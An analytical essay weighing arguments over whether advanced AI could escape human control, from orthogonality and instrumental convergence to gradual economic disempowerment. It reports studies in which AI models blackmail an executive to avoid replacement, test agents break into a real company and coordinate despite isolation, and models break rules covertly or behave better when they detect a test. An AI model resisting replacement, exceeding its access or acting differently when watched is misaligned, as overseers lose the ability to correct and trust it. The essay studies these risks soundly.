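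This is a good argument against early extinction but a weaker one against loss of control. Kings depended on farmers for food, but the farmers did not rule. Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can withhold what the other side needs, which takes organisation and a willingness to suffer in the meantime. A machine that wanted human labour could also pay for it or persuade people to provide it. Richards and colleagues consider whether a superintelligence might manipulate people into building power stations or using weapons for it, and they recommend training people and developing software to resist manipulation, as companies already do against phishing. That seems worth doing, but given the persuasion results of 2026, it is a weak defence.

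Writers on loss of control now describe in more detail what machines would need to escape human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a combination of capabilities, including deceiving people about a system's aims and keeping copies of itself running in various circumstances. It adds that what a system has access to and who is watching it also matter. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, and it comes from people who take the danger seriously. The report also distinguishes systems that actively undermine oversight from a passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for important decisions until they can no longer direct it.

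The passive route requires much less of the machine. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that control exists at different levels, and that people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence. Someone may lose control over a single decision and keep control over the organisation that makes it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the relationship as a difference:

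*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

Here *C*_AI stands for the capabilities of AI systems that have serious consequences, and *C*_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt what the systems do. Nobody can measure either quantity, so the formula can't predict anything, but it helps state what the second premise requires. The gap can widen because machines improve, people connect them to more things, or oversight weakens. A limited system used in many important places may be harder to control than a much more capable one that is isolated. A widening gap doesn't prove that control is already inadequate.

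Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people can keep *C*_control high. They think people can control AI without first giving it the right aims, and that this doesn't look particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this and several of their other theses, including the claim that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible. The disagreement is partly about the kind of AI each side has in mind. Locks, audits and limited permissions work well against a system that is no more capable than the people who set them up, but much less is known about how they would work against many systems that are better at finding the gaps.

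Richards and colleagues regard every major step towards a fully automated economy as a chance for people to notice the danger and intervene. The steps will be visible, since nobody can build a chip factory in secret. But an automated port or mine will be an ordinary investment for the company that pays for it. To intervene, a government would have to stop a profitable project that had harmed nobody, because of what it might make possible once many other companies had automated too.

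## The view that capable machines need not threaten people

A machine that could take control of the world would still need a reason to try. Many scientists who aren't alarmed think it would have none, because evolution gave the urge to dominate to certain animals, and engineers have no need to build it into a computer. They reject the third premise, or at least the part of it about the machines' aims. (People might also lose out to machines with no hostile aims, simply by competing with them, which is a separate argument.)

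### Intelligence without ambition

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They argue that intelligence, like horns and claws, helps an animal survive but doesn't give it a drive to dominate. People confuse intelligence with that drive, they say, because intelligence was a key to social rank among our often violent primate ancestors. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they never needed a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

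Zador and LeCun draw some of their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and only competing males sometimes fight. The two sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so something other than intelligence must explain the fighting, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. They add that people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

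The psychologist Steven Pinker had argued much the same a year earlier, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*. He wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that human reasoning comes with a desire to beat rivals only because natural selection is competitive. A designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. He thought fearing a takeover made about as much sense as fearing that jet planes would swoop down and seize cattle because they fly better than eagles. But a jet has no goals, so the comparison suits a calculator better than a machine that makes plans.

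Vinge partly agreed, since he thought a creature built from scratch might be more benign than people are. He also thought much of the deadliness people inherited may be unnecessary in a world where losers adopt the winners' methods and join their enterprises. On this reasoning, intelligence amplification is the route that preserves those inherited drives.

However, companies first train today's leading AI systems to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of scheming, bargaining and the fear of death, and only then train them to behave well. A model that did not evolve may still have learned how a threatened person acts. It may have acquired something like human drives, or only the ability to imitate them, but the difference matters less once the model can send emails and run programs.

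### Why a machine might seek power anyway

Those who give the standard answer accept nearly everything Pinker says about intelligence and wanting. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) used the name "orthogonality thesis" for the idea that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning one an agent values for its own sake.

But the thesis also gives reason to worry, because a mind with no evolutionary past might lack people's decency as well as their aggression. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes Bostrom's observation that an intelligent member of a social species might feel loyalty to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Somebody could build a shmoo, but Pinker gives no reason to think that builders will.

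Bostrom's second idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have similar intermediate ones. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had developed it in 2008. A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stay on because, as Russell often points out, it can't fetch coffee after somebody has switched it off. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to protect that goal, since it will make fewer if people change it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a machine whose only goal is to prove theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or buy more computing. There are exceptions, such as the goal of doing nothing, but they seem rare.

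A machine could want power without testosterone or any pleasure in ruling people, if it valued power as a means to other goals. People value money in this way. Money is too recent for evolution to have given them an instinct for it, but almost everyone wants some because it helps with nearly everything else.

### How much power, and at what cost

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon suspect that the argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they argue that people would lose control only to a machine with general intelligence, while orthogonality holds only for instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to an end. General intelligence would include the ability to reflect on one's goals, so a machine that had it might notice that its goal was absurd and drop it. Bales and colleagues reply that many people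 in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. The reply seems good enough, because planning, persuasion and engineering may decide who has control, and a machine could be superb at all of these without reflecting on its goals.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more damaging objection. Bostrom's arguments show that a brilliant machine with dreadful goals is possible, but people treat them as proof that it is likely. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel similarly points out that nobody will pick a machine's goals at random from all possible goals. Developers' intentions, the training material and the limits of the technology will narrow them down. Orthogonality therefore doesn't establish how probable a bad outcome is, because that depends on the goals that training produces.

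The argument from instrumental convergence has a similar gap. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people tend to conflate. The weakest is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that a wide range of intelligent agents will pursue power. The argument for alarm depends on a third, that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A machine may also have several goals, some of which rule out actions that would advance the others.

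Some researchers have tried to prove that machines will seek power. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, defines the power of a situation *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* itself, which they subtract because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and E is the average over all the reward schemes the agent might have. Turner and colleagues proved, roughly, that situations with more options have at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the possible states. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, so most shufflings favour staying on.

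A simplified case shows how the counting works. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, enter a room with two possible final states, or enter a room with three. If each of the six states is equally likely to be its favourite, the chance that it prefers to be off is one in six. Thorstad then adds a place he calls Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 94 states, there is a 94 percent chance that the agent will go there and stay. By this reasoning, developers could make most machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. That seems implausible, presumably because a clever machine would see that the 94 states are all much the same. But if so, counting states doesn't show that the machine will resist being switched off either.

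Thorstad gives the example of a man who meets an old lady at a crossing. The man could rob, blackmail or murder her, and most ways of rearranging his values would favour a crime, but this doesn't make him likely to commit one. The example seems decisive against predicting what an agent will do by counting the possible values that favour each action. It is a much weaker objection to the informal argument, because a machine with a large unfinished task has a reason to avoid being switched off, regardless of how we count its options.

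Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is right in the idea that they will. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes. An agent that maximizes its expected utility can't lose by choosing an option that allows everything another does and more. But many pairs of options can't be ranked this way, and his proof of this works for any number of outcomes above two. With four outcomes, for example, option A might let the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and make the other three equally likely, while option B lets it raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of one half and leaves the others at one sixth each.

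| Agent | Value of option A | Value of option B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants the power to prevent a disaster, while the hard-to-please one wants the power to get its favourite outcome. Nobody can say which option an agent will probably take without knowing something about its goals.

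One important exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. It is at least as good as anything else for every such agent, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts most about machines with a good chance of total control. It predicts much less in a world of many strong rivals, where grabbing for power is risky and means giving up other things an agent might want. So the speed of AI progress affects machines' motives as well as their abilities. If Thorstad is right that no intelligence explosion is coming, a machine is less likely to be able to gain total control, and so has less reason to try.

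Tarsney notes that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

### The case that training will miss its target

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the most alarming version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, without assuming that a machine's goals are random. Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing it line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system is aiming at. Many different aims would lead to the same good behaviour during training, and most of them would lead to different behaviour in other situations.

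Yudkowsky and Soares, unlike LeCun, use evolution to argue that capable machines could threaten people. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but people ended up wanting sweet food and sex, and when they became clever enough they invented sugar-free sweeteners and contraception. A machine that people train to be helpful might likewise come to want something that resembles helpfulness only under training conditions. If it were also superintelligent, it wouldn't need to hate people to threaten them, because it would have uses for the matter and energy they live on and a reason to stop them from building a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that whatever people learn from the failures of weak systems has to work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone. They therefore want an international ban on building superintelligence.

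Small failures of the kind they describe are common. Developers rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points without finishing the race. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests once keys were plentiful. In the first case, the developers had rewarded the wrong thing. In the second, the reward was right, but the system learned a goal that matched it only in training.

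Thorstad accepts such cases but doubts that they will grow into catastrophes. A machine that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but threatens nobody. To threaten people, a machine would have to care far too little about whether it disempowers them, or value something else enough to outweigh that concern. He thinks no known example comes close, and many involve very simple systems. Language models, by contrast, understand what people mean. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to test cancer cures as quickly as possible. Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and it refused for the right moral reasons.

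Pinker went further and called these scenarios self-refuting. In his view, they assume that people smart enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and that a machine able to rewire brains would be unable to understand an instruction. He argued that understanding what a speaker means is part of intelligence.

That is a good reply to the fear of a machine that takes orders too literally, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares. If thinking and wanting are different things, as Pinker argued in his first point, a machine can know exactly what people want without wanting it too, just as a con artist understands honest dealing. GPT-4o's answer shows that it could recognize the right thing to say, and probably that its training had made it inclined to say it. The two sides disagree about whether the same inclination would govern a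 much stronger system acting alone over months.

The comparison with evolution has a weakness too. Unlike evolution, developers can to some extent foresee the equivalent of contraception, talk to the systems they are shaping and correct them when they go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore depends heavily on their claim that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over. They are probably right that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence's aims, but that is much better evidence for a serious risk of catastrophe than for the near certainty in their title.

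### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith estimated the risk by dividing the argument into six steps, assigning each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplying the probabilities. A system is aligned, roughly, if its aims lead it to behave as its designers intended.

| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
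|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until humanity is fully disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
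| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5 percent and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the steps. He called the numbers subjective and unstable, and said his main point was that the risk is disturbingly substantial. In 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

Small changes to the individual figures can produce a change of that size. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12 percent, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8 percent. Few people could say with confidence whether their figure for step three should be 30 or 50 percent, so an estimate by this method should span at least 1.8 to 12 percent. The result also changes over time. Someone who now considers the first two steps settled, and keeps the rest of Carlsmith's figures, gets 9.9 percent.

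Multiplying can also hide how the steps depend on each other. Suppose machines are equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of six steps has a 90 percent chance if they are hard to control and a 30 percent chance if they are easy. Taken alone, each step has a 60 percent chance, and multiplying six of those together gives less than 5 percent. But the true chance that all six happen is about 27 percent, because each step that comes true is evidence that machines are hard to control. A proper estimate would give the second step a 75 percent chance if the first has happened, and the third an 84 percent chance if the first two have. Carlsmith did make each step conditional on the earlier ones, but people find it difficult to imagine that several unwelcome things have already happened and then estimate the next one afresh.

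A chain of steps also covers only one route to disaster. Bales and colleagues mention that people might deliberately give a machine the goal of seeking power, in which case instrumental convergence isn't needed to explain the goal. Carlsmith's extra point or two has to cover all such routes. On the other hand, the steps leave little room for people to notice a disaster under way and stop it, unless the estimator allows for that at step five. The calculation is most useful for finding out where two people disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares would put steps three to five near 100 percent, and LeCun would put step four near zero.

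### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

In 2018, Pinker could write that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the lab. Aengus Lynch and colleagues have since tested 16 models from several companies for such behaviour in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave each model a goal and access to the email of a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned that the firm's direction now conflicted with its goal, that an executive was about to replace it, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of trials, and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat of replacement, none of the models blackmailed anyone.

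These models had no evolved survival instinct and nobody had asked them to protect themselves, so the result is hard to reconcile with Zador and LeCun's view that such behaviour needs an evolutionary history. It is weaker evidence of what models do in ordinary use, because the researchers had made blackmail the obvious move and left few others open. A model trained on human stories may have continued the scenario as such stories usually go. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case outside tests.

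In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

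The agents went after a real company's computers because these looked useful for a narrow task, not because they wanted power for its own sake. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. In Thorstad's terms, the incident supports the claim that agents will pursue useful kinds of access against people's wishes, but not the claim that they would disempower humanity to get it. The incident is also relevant to whether copies of a model would act together, since hundreds of copies did so here without being told to.

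In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems, reported on training models to consider a written set of rules against deception before they act. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert rule-breaking across their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. Developers can therefore greatly reduce bad conduct in capable systems once they have found it. But the trained models also recognized more often that they were being tested, which itself made them behave better. In the blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 was far more likely to blackmail when its output described the situation as real than when it described it as a test.

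Good test results are limited evidence about far more capable systems. A stronger model will presumably be better at telling a test from real use, so its good behaviour in tests will mean less. Bad results are somewhat more informative about later systems, because they show that present training can fail in this way. But they don't show that the failure will still occur in those systems, whose developers will have studied it.

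### Machines that care

Hinton doesn't think people will keep a superintelligence obedient, and he wants developers to stop trying. At a conference in Toronto, BetaKit reported, he proposed giving AI systems maternal instincts: "We need to think of AIs as our mothers and us as the babies." A baby is much less intelligent than its mother but has a good deal of control over what she does, because she cares about it more than about herself. Hinton added that only AI systems like this could protect people from rogue ones. He "optimistically" put the risk that AI leads to human extinction over the next thirty years at below 15 percent; he had earlier said 10 to 20 percent.

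The proposal has one advantage over obedience. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), Hinton wants the commitment to last even if machines become able to change their own programming. Instrumental convergence would help. A mother who could take a pill to stop loving her child would refuse it, because taking it would leave the child worse off. A machine that really cared about people would protect that goal for the same reason, but it would have no such reason to protect a rule it only tolerated.

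But maternal care evolved, just as the urge to dominate did. If AI systems don't inherit the urge to dominate, they won't inherit maternal care either, and people will have to train it into them. IBTimes UK notes that researchers have no reliable method for making a future superintelligence put human safety first. Hinton's idea gives researchers a goal, perhaps a better one than obedience, but they would pursue it with the same methods that Yudkowsky and Soares think will fail.

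Hinton's comparison of machines to mothers also gives reasons for worry. Mothers favour their own children, sometimes at the expense of other people's, so machines that each cared for one country or one company could still fight. Babies also grow up and take over their own affairs, but in Hinton's picture people never would. Hinton wrote on one slide that the machines should want people to realize "their full but rather limited potential". Even if his approach succeeded completely, the machines would make the important decisions, so people would survive but be disempowered.

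### The danger of obedient machines

Zador and LeCun end by considering the worst case, a third world war that armies of superintelligent robots might fight. They say that even then the robots would remain under human command. They mean to reassure readers about robots, but the physicist Michael Nielsen thinks this describes the main danger. Nielsen (2025), *ASI existential risk*, argues that whether machines escape control matters little compared with how much destructive power they make available to whoever, or whatever, directs them.

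Nielsen worries that there may be a "recipe for ruin", some cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. Bostrom had earlier called this possibility the vulnerable world hypothesis. Nobody knows of such a recipe, and there may be none. But a superintelligence that was good at finding useful truths would also be good at finding dangerous ones, just as the physics behind modern electronics and medicine also led to nuclear weapons. Some people would use them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists, and its leaders worked on chemical and biological weapons to bring about an apocalypse. They killed dozens of people, and Nielsen thinks they fell short of their aim mostly because they were not competent enough.

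Companies would train their systems to refuse such requests, but Nielsen thinks this can't last, because armies, idealists and rival states will want systems without such limits, and people can adapt the methods for building a safe system to build an unsafe one. "Understand the world as well as possible" is also a much clearer target than "be safe", which people have to keep renegotiating. Making people cleverer wouldn't help either, since the danger comes from what any greater intelligence can discover. That removes most of what was left of Vinge's hope for intelligence amplification.

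Nielsen believes that many of the people working on alignment at AI companies have made a catastrophe more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong. Christiano helped develop a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, with the aim of making AI systems behave. The same method made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped start the current AI race. Nielsen would rather see people strengthen institutions and defences outside the companies.

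Nielsen thinks the best reply to his argument is that societies usually deal with new dangers as they appear. They can control equipment, watch for plots and use AI for defence. He imagines telling people in 5000 BCE that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power. They would have expected ruin, but law and government improved. He thinks this adaptation will keep working for a while, then fail if abilities grow faster than institutions. The outcome depends on whether a cheap recipe for ruin exists and whether defence against it is possible, and he doesn't claim to know either.

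His conclusion about alignment research is more doubtful. If companies are going to build superintelligence anyway, work on its aims removes one way for it to go wrong, even if it doesn't reduce the danger from users. The work does harm only if it brings the machines much sooner, or makes people willing to use machines they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. ChatGPT is some evidence that alignment research can do this, but commercial and military competition might have produced the same race a year or two later.

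## Whether people could hold their place in competition with machines

People could lose control even if no machine tried to take it. Suppose every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Each company, army and ministry would still gain by replacing a person with something cheaper and better. After enough of these replacements, the institutions that now serve people might no longer need them. This case also falls under the third premise, that competition with the machines could leave people badly placed even if the machines have no hostile aims.

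Vinge expected much of this in 1993. He thought automation would take over higher and higher jobs as the Singularity approached, until a small and shrinking elite did all the truly productive work. He wrote that the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true. The competitive advantage that made him think a ban futile would also drive each of these smaller replacements of workers by machines. The remark he borrowed from Drexler, that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens, was about nanotechnology, but it applies at least as well to AI. Vinge did not explain how a government would come to that decision.

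### Selection among machines

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition selects for machines that push people aside. Natural selection happens in any population, biological or not, whose members differ, whose later versions resemble earlier ones, and in which some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet these conditions, since companies adapt them to different purposes, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers copy what works and drop the rest.

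Hendrycks imagines companies giving AI agents open-ended jobs, such as planning a marketing campaign, and telling them not to break the law. A less scrupulous company tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. That agent has more options and does better, so rivals copy the approach. After a system has run for months without needing correction, supervising it starts to look like a waste of money. Companies let their agents use bank accounts, then let them hire and fire. Nobody in the story wants to give up control, but companies that hold back lose business to their rivals.

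Small advantages compound quickly. If half of all agents obey the law and half cut corners, and the corner-cutters spread 10 percent faster with each round of copying, they make up about 91 percent of the population after 24 rounds and 99 percent after 48. With a new round every month, 48 rounds take four years.

However, the result depends entirely on the assumed 10 percent, and people have some influence over that number. If courts heavily fined companies whose agents broke the law, law-abiding agents would spread faster. Dog breeders have similarly favoured tameness for thousands of years. In one of Hendrycks's own examples, Microsoft's Internet Explorer died out because users found it slow and insecure, despite the company's efforts to force it on them. Competition worked well there because users could see the faults themselves. It works much less well when somebody else suffers the harm,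 or when a system seems more useful than it is.

Hendrycks also uses the word "selfish" broadly, for behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever its motive. He says an AI that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense, but the same was true of the power loom. His more worrying claim is that machines which deceive people or are hard to remove will outlast the others. Ordinary software that is hard to remove already persists in this way, since banks keep running decades-old programs that would be risky to replace.

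People might stay useful by adding a different point of view to a team of machines. Hendrycks grants that a jury may be more accurate than a single expert, but says this isn't true of a jury of adults and toddlers. Chess, where Vinge had wanted to see mixed teams, gives some support to both sides. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner seems to add little.

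### What people gain from being needed

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions need people to do their work, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may matter more, although it's hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it. They call the loss of both influences gradual disempowerment.

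In the economy, this influence works through wages. American consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the United States, and workers receive about 60 percent of national income. Companies make coffee because people who earn wages want coffee. If machines do the work, the money goes to the machines' owners, and companies will produce whatever the owners want or their machines buy on their behalf.

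Companies have reasons besides competition to replace people with machines. Employers pay payroll taxes and must follow safety rules for human workers, but not for software. People may also stop training for a job because they expect machines to take it. Even if they are wrong, employers are then left with little choice but to buy the machine. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would soon do better. Radiologists are still in demand, and hospitals would now be very short of them if they had followed his advice.

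States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Police officers may also refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. If a government got its revenue from taxes on AI companies and used machines to watch the streets and draft the laws, it would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. People without votes can revolt as a last resort, but a revolution might fail if the government could predict it.

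Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or similar sources and so have less need to bargain with taxpayers. Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, reported in 2011 that oil did not generally promote dictatorship, while Michael Ross has argued that it has helped autocrats survive since the 1970s. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's new independence from taxpayers if the institutions come first. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a state that could run without people.

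The argument is more speculative for culture. Ideas have always needed living people to pass them on, so a creed that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Machines that create and spread ideas themselves would remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Later models were trained on stories about Sydney, and users could then get other companies' models to imitate it with a few lines of text. The harm was small, and it took human journalists and readers to make Sydney famous.

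Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one institution to correct another only moves the problem from one to the other. If the state taxed AI companies to support people who had lost their wages, for example, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them, and the companies could use their new wealth to lobby it, as tobacco companies did for decades. A country that accepted slower growth to keep people in charge might also fall behind countries that didn't.

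Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while having less say over what happens. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now produce remarkable work inside states that other people run. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford land, energy or food, because machines can use these resources more profitably. The severe outcome is bad on almost any view, but how bad the mild one is depends on how much self-government is worth to people who are otherwise well off.

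### A partner who is better at everything

Many economists would say that this story overlooks comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at every task. The gain depends on how good each party is at a task relative to the other things it could be doing. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, explains this clearly in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. A venture capitalist who types faster than anyone else still hires a secretary, because an hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend on deals.

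The same can be true of machines. In Smith's example, some amount of computing power can do either $1,000 worth of medical work or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor can do $200 worth of medical work. Using the computing power for medicine would waste $1,000, so the patient sees the human doctor, even though the machine is five times as productive at medicine.

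Smith's conclusion depends on computing power being scarce. Suppose that a machine costs $1 an hour to run and writes ten reports in that time, while a person writes one equally good report. If anyone can have another machine for $1 an hour, a report costs 10 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than 10 cents an hour to write one. Now suppose that there are only a few machines and that chip designers will pay $200 an hour for them. A machine-written report then costs $20, so a person can earn up to $20 an hour, with no improvement in their own skills. The limit on the person's wage *w* is

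*w* ≤ *c* × *p*,

where *p* is the hourly price of a machine and *c* is the number of machine-hours needed to do what the person does in one hour, in this case 0.1.

The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches much the same limit for a whole economy in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that machines with enough computing power can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what people do, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. Wages don't have to fall for that share to shrink. If machines did 99 times as much work as people, people would receive about 1 percent of income, but 1 percent of an economy a hundred times the size of today's would be more than they earn now.

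Restrepo also thinks people may keep some jobs forever. According to Fortune (2026), his reason is that much of today's work isn't important enough to be worth the computing power. This is good news for people who want a job, but it supports the fear that people would stop mattering to institutions, because a strike by people doing such work would no longer worry anyone much.

People might keep some important work for longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts by observing that seeing, moving and handling objects take far more computing power than people expect. If essential physical work requires enough computing power, people could keep doing it for a long time and earn a lasting share of income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that people could also be the final checkers of machines' work, because a company may be legally liable for mistakes in unchecked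 work. But the paper describes people's advantage in several of these areas as precarious, since machines may learn to do the checking too.

Smith goes further and argues that computing power can never become abundant enough to make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society will always find better uses for it. That is true, but it doesn't determine how high wages will be. In the example, a person still has a comparative advantage in writing reports when the work pays 10 cents an hour. If manufacturers can keep adding machines cheaply, competition will push the price of a machine down towards the cost of supplying one more, however valuable the best uses are. Smith's best evidence for lasting scarcity is that the cost of a new chip factory doubles about every four years.

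### A gain without a living wage

Someone who could otherwise earn only 5 cents an hour doubles their income by writing reports for 10 cents an hour, but still doesn't earn enough to buy lunch. Matthew Barnett makes this point in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), and it seems decisive against the claim that comparative advantage alone ensures good wages.

Barnett uses a standard model of production in which output is

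*Y* = *AL*ᵃ*K*ᵇ.

Here *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and railways, and *A* is the level of technology. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is *aAL*ᵃ⁻¹*K*ᵇ. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 going to land, whose supply is fixed. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 and everything else stays the same, wages fall by 84 percent. If capital also grows a hundredfold, they fall by 37 percent. Technology that made the whole economy about 60 percent more productive would offset that fall.

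Wages could rise for many years if technology improved fast enough. Barnett is pessimistic about the long run because he thinks technology must eventually reach physical limits, while land and energy remain scarce. When workers compete only with other people, wages can't stay below subsistence, because some workers starve and the survivors' labor becomes more valuable. If they competed with machines, the lowest possible wage would instead depend on what a machine needs to keep running, which could be much less than a person needs. Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century.

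Horses show that something can remain useful and still lose its place. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, although they could still pull things and their food had become cheaper. Smith explains that city land and human care were the scarce resources, and people found more profitable uses for both once they had motor vehicles. He thinks energy could be the scarce resource for people, if AI companies bid its price up so far that households couldn't afford electricity or food.

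But horses owned nothing, whereas a family with enough land and tools to support itself can refuse any trade that would leave it worse off, and it gets richer if land becomes more valuable. A family that rents its home and buys its food lacks this protection. Smith gives the example of the Colorado River, where farm businesses use most of the water and nearby households sometimes go short. The comparison with horses is therefore much more worrying for people who live only on wages than for people who own what the machines need.

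### Living on ownership and votes

If people can't rely on wages, they might live on dividends or public payments. They wouldn't need a large share of the economy. If output grew tenfold and people received only a tenth of it, they would have as much in total as the economy produces today, though land and energy might cost more. Barnett says he is forecasting low wages, not starvation.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would keep people in control. They cite Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocrats, who held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, which is somewhat comforting, but the people who overtook them respected their property. Owners of AI shares would also depend on courts and police to enforce their claims, and machines might by then be doing much of that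 work.

Retired people are a better example for the optimists. Most of them do no paid work, yet governments spend a great deal on them and politicians are afraid to offend them. An institution can therefore serve people it doesn't need as workers. However, retired people vote alongside workers who expect to retire one day, and the state still needs those workers. Nobody knows whether governments would keep paying pensions if there were no workers.

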